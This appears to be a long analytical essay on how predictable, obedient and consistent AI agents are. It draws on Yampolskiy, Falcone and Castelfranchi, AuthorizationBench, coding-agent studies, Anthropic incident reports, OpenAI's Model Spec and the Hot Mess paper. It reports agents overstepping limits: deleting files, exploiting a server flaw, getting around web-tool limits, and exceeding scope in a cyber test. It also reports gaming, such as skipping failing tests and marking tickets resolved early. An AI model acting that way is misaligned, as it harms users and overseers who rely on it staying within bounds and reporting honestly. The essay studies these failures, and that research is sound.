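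The argument also rules out only perfect prediction. Predicting most of a superintelligence's decisions wouldn't make anyone its equal, so the argument has to assume that the person predicts all of them. Refuting that assumption shows only that the person gets at least one decision wrong, perhaps one in a thousand. The published version of the paper has a more exact subtitle, which *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) lists as "On the Impossibility of Accurately Predicting All Actions of a Smarter Agent". Yampolskiy accepts that statistical prediction can do better than chance.

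This is less comforting for users than it sounds, because the unforeseen decisions aren't a random sample. They include the ones in which the agent finds a better option than the observer would have, which are the main reason users want a capable agent.

The proof also compares people only with a superintelligence, so it doesn't establish that one travel agent is less predictable than another that is slightly worse. *Unpredictability and the Increasing Difficulty of AI Alignment for Increasingly Intelligent AI* tries to fill that gap. It argues that an agent needs a good model of a complex environment to act well in it, and that a more intelligent agent has a better model. Anyone predicting the agent has to capture that model, so prediction gets harder with each improvement. The essay also argues that a less intelligent predictor is unlikely to make up for its worse model by being faster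 or simpler, because more intelligent agents have usually been under more pressure to be fast and efficient too, which leaves the predictor little waste to exploit.

A better model of the world can make an agent's choices less varied. A strong chess player who can give checkmate in one move will do so, while a beginner may overlook the mate and play almost anything. An observer who sees the mate can therefore predict the strong player more easily. Drivers who know the city may all take the ring road, while a driver who is lost might take almost any route. A better model makes an agent less predictable when it reveals options that the observer can't see.

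### Measuring surprise

Yampolskiy suggests measuring the amount of unpredictability by Bayesian surprise, which is how far an observation shifts the observer's beliefs. Itti and Baldi, in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, used it to study where people look when they watch video. The observer starts with a probability P(M) for each hypothesis M about how the world works. After an observation D, Bayes' theorem turns this into a new probability P(M | D). For a list of separate hypotheses, the surprise is

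$$S(D) = \sum_M P(M \mid D)\,\log_2 \frac{P(M \mid D)}{P(M)}.$$

Itti and Baldi call the unit a "wow". An observation that leaves every belief unchanged scores zero.

Suppose the Lisbon user thinks there is an 80% chance that the agent treats meetings as fixed and a 20% chance that it treats them as movable. They think an agent that treats meetings as fixed would move this one 5% of the time, and an agent that treats them as movable would move it 80% of the time. The agent moves the meeting. By Bayes' theorem, the user is now 80% sure that it treats meetings as movable. The surprise is 0.8 × log₂(4) + 0.2 × log₂(¼), or 1.2 wows.

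The user of the dice program already knows that the die is fair. A roll of four has a probability of one in six, so it is less likely than the moved meeting (one in five), but it scores zero wows because it teaches the user nothing about the program. *Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing* (Zarcone, van Schijndel and colleagues, 2016) gives a similar example of a television that has lost its signal, where the random dots are a great surprise when they first appear but soon become the most boring programme possible. Each new pattern of dots is still as hard to predict as the last. That difficulty is captured by a different measure, surprisal, which is −log₂ of an event's probability and ignores any change in belief.

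Bayesian surprise is therefore a poor measure of how predictable an agent's actions are, because it tracks how much the user is still learning about the agent. A beginner already convinced that a chess engine is far better than they are will learn little about it from another baffling move, though they still can't guess the next one. If they were weighing hypotheses about the position on the board, the same move might surprise them a great deal, so the score also depends on which beliefs the observer counts. Surprise also fades with experience even when the difference in intelligence between predictor and agent stays the same, so Yampolskiy's rule of thumb that surprise is proportional to that difference can't hold in general. The measure is better suited to showing when a user should reconsider how much discretion the agent has. A user who has just had a 1.2-wow surprise has good reason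 to do so.

### Predicting with help, and checking afterwards

People can use paper or a computer to help them predict an agent. A reader commenting on Arbital's article on Vinge's principle points out that someone could work through Deep Blue's calculations on paper and arrive at its exact moves. This would take an absurd amount of time, but no extra insight. A quicker way to predict a software agent is to run a second copy of it on a copy of the mailbox and watch what it does. The real run may still turn out differently, because fares change, colleagues reply, and an agent may behave differently on two runs of the same request.

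Yampolskiy also cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no single method can determine, for every possible program, whether it will show a given kind of behaviour. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer a closely related argument about AI safety by pointing out that engineers build reliable calculators, even though no method can tell, for every possible program, whether it will always behave like a calculator. A supplier has to predict only its own agent, and can design it to be easier to predict. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that the burden of proof is on the engineers, because a system flexible enough to carry out any computation is unpredictable by default.

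They also make their own argument, meant to cover outcomes as well as actions. They say that no intelligent system can know with certainty how its own deliberation will turn out before going through it. If a simple procedure could predict whether an agent's behaviour will stay within some safe set of outcomes, a sufficiently intelligent agent could apply the procedure to itself and know the result in advance. They conclude that no such procedure exists.

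The argument depends heavily on the words "with certainty". Its first premise doesn't rule out a forecast that is right 99% of the time, which would be very useful to the Lisbon user. Some outcomes also don't depend on the agent's deliberation. For example, a prepaid card with 900 euros on it limits what the agent can spend, whatever it decides.

A user can also wait for the agent's proposal and then judge it. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* notes that it is easier to decide whether an output is acceptable after seeing it, especially for safety. The Lisbon user couldn't have guessed the Porto route, but can look up the train in two minutes once the agent proposes it.

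People may be unable to check a plan made by a smarter agent. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, imagines showing a sketch of an air conditioner to someone in the 11th century who wants to cool their house. They would understand a plan to run river water over nearby surfaces, but they couldn't recognise the air conditioner as a solution without knowing more physics. He calls an agent strongly uncontainable when it can win with options that people wouldn't understand even if they glimpsed them in advance. People who check an agent's flight bookings are nowhere near that point, but a small business owner who checks its tax planning may be closer to it. Demski and Garrabrant also worry that people can't rely on their own judgement of proposals that a powerful search has optimised to look good to them.

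### Where the bounds come from

Yudkowsky calls an agent cognitively uncontainable in a domain when a person can't hold all of its possible strategies in mind. For a beginner, the best chess programs are uncontainable on the board but easy to contain off it, since the beginner knows they won't knock over the pieces. This remains true however well they play, because they can only output moves.

Yudkowsky also warns that an observer has to be right about what a program can affect, because every game takes place in the real world. In his far-fetched example, a program that plays noughts and crosses perfectly can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategy, unless it can turn its circuits into a radio, reach the internet and offer a bystander $20,000 to punch the opponent.

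An agent with access to the user's mailbox needs no such exotic route, because its "board" includes everyone the user can write to and anything those people might do in reply. The user can still foresee some limits, because physics and airline timetables apply to every agent. Other limits hold only because someone has withheld a tool or a permission, or because the agent follows its instructions, which agents sometimes fail to do.

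Yudkowsky also points out that an agent can be uncontainable without being smarter than people. It may be less competent overall and still surprise them by searching possibilities that people find hard to explore. Surprising behaviour is therefore weak evidence of high intelligence, and users can't assume that a mediocre agent will be easy to predict.

### When there is only one right answer

Greater capability makes an agent more predictable when there is only one best answer and the observer knows it. Someone who knows that 17 × 24 is 408 can predict what a good calculator will give, but can't reliably predict what a child who is still learning to multiply will write. Vinge's principle doesn't apply to such cases, because it covers only domains too complicated for perfect play. According to Arbital, the key premise is that the problem is "rich", meaning that more computing power would keep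 yielding better solutions. Noughts and crosses isn't rich, because people can explore it completely.

The two conditions, that the answer is unique and that the observer knows it, both matter. The product of two 12-digit numbers is unique, but a user who asks for it probably doesn't know it. They can predict that the agent's answer will be right, but not what its digits will be. If three hotels are equally close, cheap and pleasant, the user may know everything about them and still be unable to predict which one a perfect agent will choose.

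How predictable a more capable agent seems depends partly on how open-ended the user's request is. A request for the 19:40 flight on Tuesday has one right answer, and a more capable agent is more likely to give it. A request to reach a conference for under 900 euros has many acceptable answers, including some the user hasn't thought of.

### When the goal isn't quite the user's

Deep Blue's programmers could accept not knowing its moves because it was built to pursue exactly what they wanted, which was to win, and it didn't matter which moves it used to do so. Yampolskiy argues that most goals are different. There are infinitely many paths to any desirable state of the world, he says, and the great majority are undesirable and unsafe, most of them with harmful side effects. A taxi passenger who can predict only that they'll reach the airport on time can't rule out that the driver will drive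 on the pavement to get there. They feel safe because they assume the driver cares about other things too.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it begs the question to say that a user can predict an agent by knowing only its goals. If a "goal" is just a summary of what the agent tends to do, the user must already be able to predict its behaviour to know the goal. If the goal is something the agent picked up in training, it may not be the one its trainers intended. For example, engineers train a robot to find the red square in a maze, but once it is out in the world and has some red paint, it begins to paint the ground red. Its success in the maze was consistent with both the intended goal and the goal of making the ground red. A goal that engineers wrote directly into the program would solve the problem, but Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't expect the most promising AI systems to have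 one.

A small mismatch between what people say they want and what they really want can also grow with capability, because optimisation amplifies it. Demski and Garrabrant discuss this under the name of Goodhart's law. Suppose the Lisbon user asks for the cheapest journey. A weak agent that compares three direct flights will do well enough, because among ordinary flights a low price is a fair guide to a good choice. A stronger agent searches thousands of combinations and may find one that costs 40 euros less, with two separate tickets, a night in an airport and an arrival at four in the morning. The user then gets a cheaper journey, as requested, but a worse one than the weak agent would have chosen. *Unpredictability and the Increasing Difficulty of AI Alignment for Increasingly Intelligent AI* concludes more generally that the more capable an agent is, the more accurately people need to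 know its goal.

As an agent becomes more capable, its user can become more confident about the part of the outcome they specified but less certain about everything they left out. This doesn't happen with every improvement, because a better agent may also be better at inferring preferences the user didn't state, such as not wanting to sleep in an airport.

### When greater capability makes an agent less predictable

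The landing-time model from the previous section helps to separate two kinds of improvement. The best time to land is θ, somewhere between 0 and 1, and the user has no idea where. Leave out any steady bias, and let the agent choose

$$d = \tfrac{1}{2} + r\left(\theta - \tfrac{1}{2}\right) + \varepsilon,$$

where r runs from 0 for an agent that ignores the calendar and the fares to 1 for an agent that makes full use of them, and ε is random error with variance s². The user's best forecast of the landing time is always the middle of the day. The average squared error of that forecast is r²/12 + s², while the user's average loss from the agent's choice is (1 − r)²/12 + s².

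Fewer random errors lower s², which makes an agent's actions easier to predict and improves its results. Making more use of what it finds raises r, which also improves its results but makes its actions harder to predict. An agent that always books the middle of the day is perfectly predictable but no better than the user's own guess. With r = 1 and no random error, the user's forecast of the landing time is typically wrong by about seven hours.

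Greater intelligence therefore makes an agent less predictable only in some cases. When an agent becomes more capable by finding and using options or information that its user lacks, the user becomes less able to foresee its particular actions. This holds only if the task allows better answers than the user knows of, and if the user has neither the time nor the tools to work them out. It applies to the request to reach the conference for under 900 euros, but not to the request for the 19:40 flight. In the conference case, a more capable agent makes the user surer of the outcome only to the extent that the conference and the budget are all the user cares about.

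## Whether capable agents keep to their instructions

A user who can't foresee an agent's steps may still be able to rely on it to stay within its instructions. But Falcone and Castelfranchi argued that the better an agent is at solving problems, choosing between alternatives and planning, the less quickly and passively it obeys, and the more likely it is to deliver something other than what its user expected. In their account, the agent departs from the request to serve the user better. They deliberately left out any goals it might have of its own.

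Such departures can make sense because users often know little about the task they are delegating. A request may be impossible to carry out, may damage something else the user cares about, or may be a poor way of getting what they want. An agent can notice this only if it is intelligent enough to work out the user's wider goals and think of alternatives, so a crude agent can only stick to the request.

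The anthropologist Lucy Suchman similarly remarked that more empowered agents are less reliable. But an agent can be obedient without being reliable. If the Lisbon user types the wrong month, an agent that checks the date with the user is more reliable than one that obediently books a useless flight.

### Help that goes beyond the request

Such an agent may give overhelp, like booking the restaurant table nobody asked for, or critical help, like booking the train instead of the flight. Falcone and Castelfranchi call doing both "critical overhelp".

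They call the resulting disputes "collaborative conflicts", because the agent causes them by trying to help. If the Lisbon user has arranged to share a taxi from the airport with a colleague, even an excellent train ticket spoils the arrangement. The agent may also repeat something the user has already done, or the user may doubt that the new plan will work.

Other conflicts are about entitlement, and can arise even when the agent chooses well. For Falcone and Castelfranchi, a user entitles an agent to do something when both know that the user is committed not to oppose it or be astonished by it. This condition is hard for a new software agent to meet, because its user may have little idea what it is likely to do. Falcone and Castelfranchi based their optimism about how users would react on a model of cooperation, and had no measurements of how often users would object.

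### Measuring how often agents overstep

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) begins with a user called Emily, who asks her agent which emails she could archive or delete. The agent gives her a list, but it also archives several threads and deletes a few promotions. Emily loses nothing important, so a test that checks only for harm would pass the agent, even though she had asked only for suggestions.

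Their benchmark, AuthorizationBench, attaches an "authorisation contract" to each task, containing the user's instruction, the criteria for completing the task, and the actions the user has not authorised. In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and lets it consult a forum. The agent finds the correct fix, but also posts sensitive code in a forum reply. Zhang and colleagues judge completion and overstepping separately, so this run counts as both a success and a violation.

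The researchers collected 44 documented cases in which agents overstepped their limits and expanded them into 286 tasks in ten domains, including travel, finance and healthcare. Each task can be completed without breaking the rules, but the software does not block forbidden actions. Another language model plays the user. It answers when the agent contacts it and refuses requests to do anything forbidden, but never warns the agent unprompted.

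Zhang and colleagues tested four models in three harnesses, with each model set to low and high "reasoning effort", which controls how much it works through a problem before acting. They ran every task once in each of the 24 combinations, producing 6,864 trajectories. Agents overstepped in 19.2% of them, and the rate ranged from 10.5% for the best combination to 26.6% for the worst. In a smaller sample, they ran each task three times, and the same agent overstepped at least once in 24.3% of cases.

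Zhang and colleagues conclude that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to overstep in one of them. This conclusion is too strong for everyday use, because they built the tasks around situations that had already led agents to misbehave. The 19.2% figure is better evidence that agents often overstep in situations that encourage it.

Agents can be tempted to overstep even without an attacker. The researchers compared ordinary pressures with malicious injections, in which a third party plants a command or a forged approval where the agent will read it. An ordinary pressure might be a tempting item next to the one the user mentioned, or a permitted route that takes more steps than a forbidden one. For the Lisbon agent, it could be a colleague's email saying that nobody would mind if the meeting moved. Across 87 pairs of tasks, agents overstepped in 23.5% of runs under ordinary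 pressure and 17.6% under malicious injection. This may be because suppliers have worked harder on making agents resist planted commands than ordinary pressures.

Agents weren't clearly more careful when overstepping would do direct harm. In 91 pairs of tasks that differed in this respect, they overstepped 17.9% of the time when it would do such harm and 20.8% when it wouldn't, a difference that could be due to chance.

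### Whether capability makes a difference

Across the 24 combinations, task completion and overstepping had a correlation of zero. The combinations that finished between 93% and 97% of their tasks included both the best and the worst at staying within bounds. An agent's record of finished work is therefore not evidence that it keeps to its instructions.

However, the zero correlation is weak evidence about Falcone and Castelfranchi's claim. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and GLM 5.3 each completed about 95% of tasks, while Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 83.1%. The first three may differ a good deal on harder work, but tasks with a five-minute limit can't show this. Gemini's lower score doesn't reflect ability alone, because at high effort the model often kept exploring until it reached the 35-step limit, which brought its completion rate down to 60.8% in one harness. The 24 combinations also contain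 only four models, so they amount to far fewer than 24 independent tests of whether capability matters. A better experiment would give a series of models, from weak to strong, the same harness and tasks.

AuthorizationBench may also undercount overstepping by the most capable agents. Zhang and colleagues count only the actions listed in each contract, and those lists are based on what earlier agents did. If a more capable agent oversteps in a way that nobody has documented, the benchmark can miss it.

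Raising the same models' reasoning effort barely changed how often they overstepped overall, from 19.3% of runs at low effort to 19.1% at high effort. But the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 17.0% to 13.9%, while the rate for Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 16.2% to 19.6%. Extra reasoning might help a model notice a boundary or find a way past it, and which effect is stronger seems to depend on the model.

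### Boundaries that nobody states

Agents can't overstep an instruction in quite the same way when the instruction states its own limits. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with programming agents in *Overeager Coding Agents*. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder that contains some rubbish, two project files and an old-looking file with the only copy of the company's production passwords. A careful agent would delete the rubbish and ask about the rest. Claude Code, running the model Sonnet 4.6, deleted every file.

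The researchers wrote 76 scenarios in two versions, identical except that one stated what the user had agreed to. In Claude Code, the model GLM-4.6 overstepped in none of the scenarios with the statement and in 17.1% of them without it. Sonnet 4.6 went from 3.9% to 15.8%. The scenarios were hand-picked, and the effect for GLM-4.6 shrank to 2.6 percentage points in a larger set where the researchers also varied the wording, files and distractions. Still, a good deal of overstepping seems to come from poor guesses about unstated limits rather than disregard for stated ones. A test that states every limit in the request will therefore understate how often agents overstep when limits are left unstated.

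Qu and colleagues then ran about 7,500 tests on 500 scenarios. Three of their models worked in all four harnesses, and overstepped at these rates:

| Harness | Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

Sonnet 4.6 overstepped about twice as often as GLM-4.6 in Claude Code, but less than half as often in Codex CLI. Because the order reversed, capability alone can't explain the pattern. Agents overstepped much less often in OpenHands, which stops to ask before continuing, than in the more permissive harnesses. They also completed slightly more tasks in OpenHands, though its overstepping figures leave out runs that timed out.

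The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. The automatic judge caught every violation that a human reviewer found in a sample of 50 runs, but about a quarter of the violations it reported were false alarms. Zhang and colleagues also found much smaller differences between harnesses, with averages from 18.1% to 19.7%, and OpenHands was only slightly better than the other two. OpenHands's large advantage in programming may depend on the tasks or on how the researchers set it up.

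### Agents that ask first

In AuthorizationBench, agents asked the user a question before finishing in 31.8% of runs. They overstepped in 14.0% of those runs and 21.6% of the rest. After Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, harness, reasoning effort and domain, the odds of overstepping were still about 40% lower when the agent had asked.

This doesn't establish that asking prevented the violations, because the adjustment doesn't hold the task constant. Some tasks may make it obvious that a doubtful step calls for a decision, which prompts the agent to ask. In others, the agent may delete a neighbouring file without treating it as a decision. If so, the kind of task affects both whether the agent asks and whether it oversteps.

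In 68.4% of the violating runs in which the agent asked a question, its first question came only after the first violation, too late to prevent it. This may make asking look less useful than it is, because most of these runs still count as ones in which the agent consulted the user.

The simulated user also always replied, never changed its mind and refused anything out of bounds, whereas a real user might be asleep or might approve something just to stop the questions. Zhang and colleagues say that studies with real people are needed before anyone treats the association as a causal benefit. If asking does help, a harness that requires an agent to ask might help too, though less so if people approve requests without reading them.

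### Complaints from users and admissions from a supplier

Benchmarks test situations that researchers thought of. To find others, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, searched 163,487 Reddit posts written between January 2025 and June 2026. They kept complaints about how an agent had behaved and left out complaints that it wasn't good enough at a task. Using a language model to help sort the posts, they found 6,623 reported failures.

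In 863 of the complaints, the agent ignored an explicit instruction. In another 763, it did something other than what was expected or agreed, as in the complaint "I approve the plan, then it quietly does something else." Users reported 498 cases in which the agent did work outside the task and 276 in which it took consequential actions without asking. Only 81 complaints were about an agent that asked when it should have carried on.

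The Reddit posts don't show that agents rarely ask needless questions, because users are more likely to post about a deleted database than about a question they didn't need to be asked. When Mittal and colleagues described the same kinds of failure to 73 experienced users, the number of Reddit reports of each kind had almost no correlation with the number of participants who had experienced it. The posts are good evidence that these failures happen to real users, but not of how often they happen.

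Contrary to a simple reading of Falcone and Castelfranchi, the group of failures that includes ignored instructions and abandoned plans fell from 31.4% of reports to 20.7% over the 18 months, as agents became much more capable. Mittal and colleagues suggest that models got better at following instructions and users responded by giving them larger jobs. The fall could also partly reflect growth in other complaints, such as agents that run on without making progress. Mittal and colleagues report no similar decline in the separate group that includes work outside the task, so agents may have become better at following explicit instructions without becoming much better at respecting users' unstated expectations.

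Users can't rely on noticing the most severe failures. Participants in the study tended to rate more severe kinds of failure as harder to notice, and they considered an agent taking consequential actions without asking both severe and hard to notice.

Suppliers have also seen overstepping in their own work. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude acted on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web tool. It also submitted a sensitive form when it shouldn't have. According to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a local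 police department a homicide tip that read, "I may have information regarding this case."

Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact. Haiku is one of its smaller models, so overstepping isn't confined to the most capable ones. A much stronger model, Claude Mythos 5, overstepped in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that examines advanced AI. The institute asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, but had deliberately left its internet access on. Anthropic had switched off the safeguards against cyberattacks that its public models have. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations.

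These cases can't show which model oversteps more often, because the tasks were so different and Anthropic gives examples from its own work without an overall rate. But a more capable agent can do more damage when it oversteps. For example, an agent that is good at breaking into networks is more dangerous in this respect than one that can only fill in forms.

### The letter of an instruction and its purpose

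A supplier could respond by training agents to do exactly what users say. The main attraction is that users can check such an agent by comparing its actions with the request, and if the request was bad, they know what to change. An agent that acts on its own view of the user's purpose might be wrong about it, and the user may find out only afterwards. Results from Qu and colleagues also suggest that agents respect most limits when the user spells them out.

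But people can't spell out every limit, and an agent can follow a request literally and still defeat its purpose. In one complaint that Mittal and colleagues collected, a programmer asked an agent to make failing tests pass, and the agent marked them to be skipped. In another, a company measured its agent on how quickly it resolved customers' support requests, and the agent marked requests as resolved before the customers had confirmed a fix.

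An agent also needs to understand the purpose of a request to know when to hold back, so judging purpose can make it more restrained as well as more adventurous. Read literally, a request to tidy a folder could include deleting the old password file. An agent leaves the file alone only if it realises that the user wants to delete rubbish but keep the company's passwords.

A small calculation shows when it might make sense for an agent to go beyond its instructions. Let p be the probability that the user would approve of an extra step, g the gain if they would, l the loss if they wouldn't, and c the cost of interrupting them with a question. On average, acting without asking is worth pg − (1 − p)l. Asking is worth pg − c, if the user always answers and the agent does as they say. Leaving the step out is worth nothing. Acting beats asking only when

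$$(1-p)\,l < c.$$

Suppose the Lisbon agent could save 110 euros by moving the meeting. It estimates a 90% chance that the user would approve, a 300-euro loss from annoying the user's colleagues if not, and a 5-euro cost for asking. Acting without asking is worth 69 euros on average and asking first is worth 94, so it should ask. It should act without asking only if it estimates the chance of approval at more than about 98%.

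A better agent will more often have good reason to be that sure, so it can justifiably ask fewer questions and do more on its own initiative. This is a favourable version of what Falcone and Castelfranchi predicted, but it works only if the agent's confidence is accurate. An agent that is 99% sure when it should be 90% sure will risk an average loss of 30 euros to avoid a question that costs 5 euros.

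Emily's case is a problem for any such calculation. Her agent was right about every email it archived or deleted, but she still had cause to complain because she had kept those decisions for herself. A designer could count this as another loss in the calculation, but it would have to apply even when the agent guesses correctly. It would also differ between users, since some would be delighted to find the promotions gone.

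### OpenAI's answer in its Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. In its previous account, *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI already told models to weigh both the letter and the spirit of instructions, and expected agents to fill in missing details while carefully controlling side effects. OpenAI revised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgement in situations their instructions don't address.

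The new version of OpenAI's Model Spec has five values, and the company calls faithfulness to human intent the foundation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both sets of limits. The model therefore may not cross a boundary that OpenAI or a developer has set just because it understands the user's purpose.

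In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compares the new version of the Spec with the old one. According to the passages he quotes, a model that follows instructions only literally fails in the cases its users didn't anticipate, where its abilities are most needed. But a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces the user's judgement with its own. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model may point out that they could regret it. It shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made.

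For the Lisbon trip, the agent could point out that moving the meeting would save 110 euros, but it shouldn't move the meeting on the assumption that the user would agree. This is critical help in the form of a proposal. Falcone and Castelfranchi allowed an agent either to propose a different plan or to carry it out directly. Under the Spec, the agent should generally propose the plan when it is unsure what the user would want. The user then has to answer more questions, and may miss a cheap fare while deciding.

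The Spec also tells models to treat the side effects of their actions as real, even when a task looks like a simulation or a test, unless someone explicitly tells them otherwise. That rule seems well suited to cases like that of Mythos 5, where a working internet connection was available alongside a simulated network. However, Mowshowitz notes with regret that users can now override the general principle of controlling and communicating side effects.

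He also criticises many of the new examples because several considerations already support their answers, so they are little help with hard cases. The Lisbon meeting is harder than the angry email because both flights keep the trip under the user's limit of 900 euros, and a reasonable person might either welcome a question about 110 euros or find it irritating. Values such as faithfulness and care don't determine how often the agent should ask.

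OpenAI admits that its current models don't fully meet its updated Model Spec, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news article based on a Reuters report. The company is exploring new training methods to make them comply. Until it succeeds, users can't tell how an agent will interpret a request just by reading in the Spec how OpenAI wants it to. They also need evidence from tests and use.

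## Whether capable agents behave consistently

Consistency is how alike an agent's behaviour is when it repeats a task. If the Lisbon user sent the same request on five mornings, with the calendar, fares and mailbox unchanged, the agent might arrange the same trip each time or five different ones. A user who can't work out what a smarter agent will do (Vingean uncertainty) could still have it try the task on a copy of the mailbox, but the trial is only useful if the agent then does the same thing with the real one.

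Runs can differ even when nothing in the world has changed. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the software normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. A different word early on can lead to a different search, which returns different flights.

A consistent agent isn't necessarily a good one. *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that makes the same mistake in every task, which would get a perfect score for consistency but be unreliable. An agent can also behave consistently when it repeats one task but inconsistently across different tasks. For example, an agent that has chosen the evening flight to Lisbon five times may not favour evening flights to Oslo.

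### Steady mistakes and scattered mistakes

In the delegation model, the agent's average loss was b² + s², a steady bias plus a random error. Statisticians split the error of any repeated task in the same way:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

Bias is the gap between the agent's average result and the right one. Variance measures how widely individual results scatter around that average. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) defines error-incoherence as variance divided by error. It is 0 if the agent makes the same mistakes every time, and 1 if all its error comes from variation between runs.

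Suppose an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, and score a success as 1 and a failure as 0. The right result is 1 and the agent's average is p, so the squared bias is (1 − p)². The variance is p(1 − p), and the two add up to 1 − p, which is simply the failure rate. Therefore

$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{p(1-p)}{1-p} = p.$$

For a set of tasks, Hägele and colleagues add up the variance over all of them and divide by the total error. Three agents show how the measure behaves:

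| Agent | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds 80% of the time on every task | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| Succeeds 95% of the time on every task | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.0475 | 0.95 |
| Always fails the same fifth of its tasks | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that improves from 80% to 95% accuracy makes a quarter as many errors. Its bias and variance both fall, but its error-incoherence rises because bias falls faster. An agent that always fails the same fifth of its tasks has the same overall accuracy as the 80% agent, but its error-incoherence is zero.

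In this squared-error version, error-incoherence is the chance that a failed run, picked at random, would succeed if the agent started the task again from the beginning. High error-incoherence therefore helps a user who can spot a failure and start again, as with a search for flights, but it helps much less once the agent has bought a ticket. If error-incoherence is low, trying again will rarely help, but the user can learn which tasks not to give the agent.

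### The Hot Mess experiments

Hägele and colleagues asked how very capable AI would fail. A common worry is that such a system would pursue the wrong goal competently and consistently, which would appear as bias. In 2023, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a member of the group, had proposed the "hot mess" theory, in which more intelligent things behave less coherently. On that view, failures would look more like industrial accidents. Hägele and colleagues give the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

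The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3, a family of openly available models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The tasks included multiple-choice questions from benchmarks on science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), 500 programming problems from real projects (SWE-bench), and questions about the model's attitude to things like being disconnected. They collected at least 30 answers or runs for each. On SWE-bench, they recorded whether the agent's code passed each automatic test and split the squared error as in the table above. For the multiple-choice questions, their main measure used logarithms instead of squares.

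Their most robust finding is that, for every model, error-incoherence was higher on questions that the model reasoned about for longer or that took an agent more actions. In an extreme case, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every attempt at a question about being disconnected.

The effect of a model's size was less clear. Hägele and colleagues compared versions of Qwen3 with up to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Larger versions made fewer errors on every group of questions. Error-incoherence fell with size on the easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, where the trend was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models followed a similar pattern on the hardest general-knowledge questions, but Meta's Llama 3 models didn't.

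They also built a small artificial case in which they could control the goal. They trained models of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped mathematical function. The larger models ended up closer to the lowest point, but their bias fell much faster than their variance, meaning that they learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

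Hägele and colleagues suggest that small errors accumulate over a run unless something corrects them. One correction is ensembling, or combining several independent attempts. When o4-mini was tested on the science questions, averaging E answers divided the variance by E and did not change the bias, so error-incoherence fell. A user could similarly ask an agent for five draft itineraries and take the most common one. This wouldn't work for trips the agent has already paid for, and Hägele and colleagues accept that ensembling is impractical when actions are hard to reverse.

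The frontier models in these experiments were current in the summer of 2025. Suppliers have since replaced them with much stronger ones, so the figures don't measure how scattered today's agents' errors are.

### What a survey of 15 people found

*The Hot Mess of AI* also reports the results of Sohl-Dickstein's 2023 survey. Four people listed 60 AI models, living things, famous people and institutions. Five others ranked these entries by intelligence, and another six ranked them by coherence, without knowing the hypothesis. The entries ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. This held separately for living things, AI models and organisations.

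The survey is weak evidence about how agents behave, because it records people's impressions. Respondents were asked to judge coherence partly by how well a single fixed goal could explain an entity's behaviour, and almost any simple thing scores well on that. A large company with thousands of employees and products is harder to explain by one goal than a thermostat is, but that doesn't mean the company would handle the same order differently on two days. The respondents may have ranked the entities partly by how complicated they were.

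### Objections to the measure

Critics of the paper said that error-incoherence has little to do with incoherence in the ordinary sense. A model that fails once in a thousand attempts at each task scores 0.999 on this measure, although most people would call it extremely dependable. A broken program that always gives the same wrong answer scores 0. The measure also counts deliberate variety as a defect whenever it leads to an error. A good rock, paper, scissors player, for example, chooses at random because an opponent could exploit any pattern.

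After this criticism, Hägele and colleagues revised their online summary to stress that they measure the composition of errors, not their frequency. The clarification answers part of the objection, but it also limits what users can conclude from the result. An agent's errors could become more incoherent every year while its user saw fewer surprises, if it made fewer errors overall.

Another objection is that question difficulty could explain the finding about length. Models reason longer about harder questions, and both people and machines make more careless mistakes on them. Hägele and colleagues had partly anticipated this. For each science question and programming task, they split a model's attempts into those longer and those shorter than its median for that item. The two halves had similar average scores, but the errors in the longer half were considerably more scattered. Because both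 halves contained the same questions, differences in difficulty between questions can't explain this.

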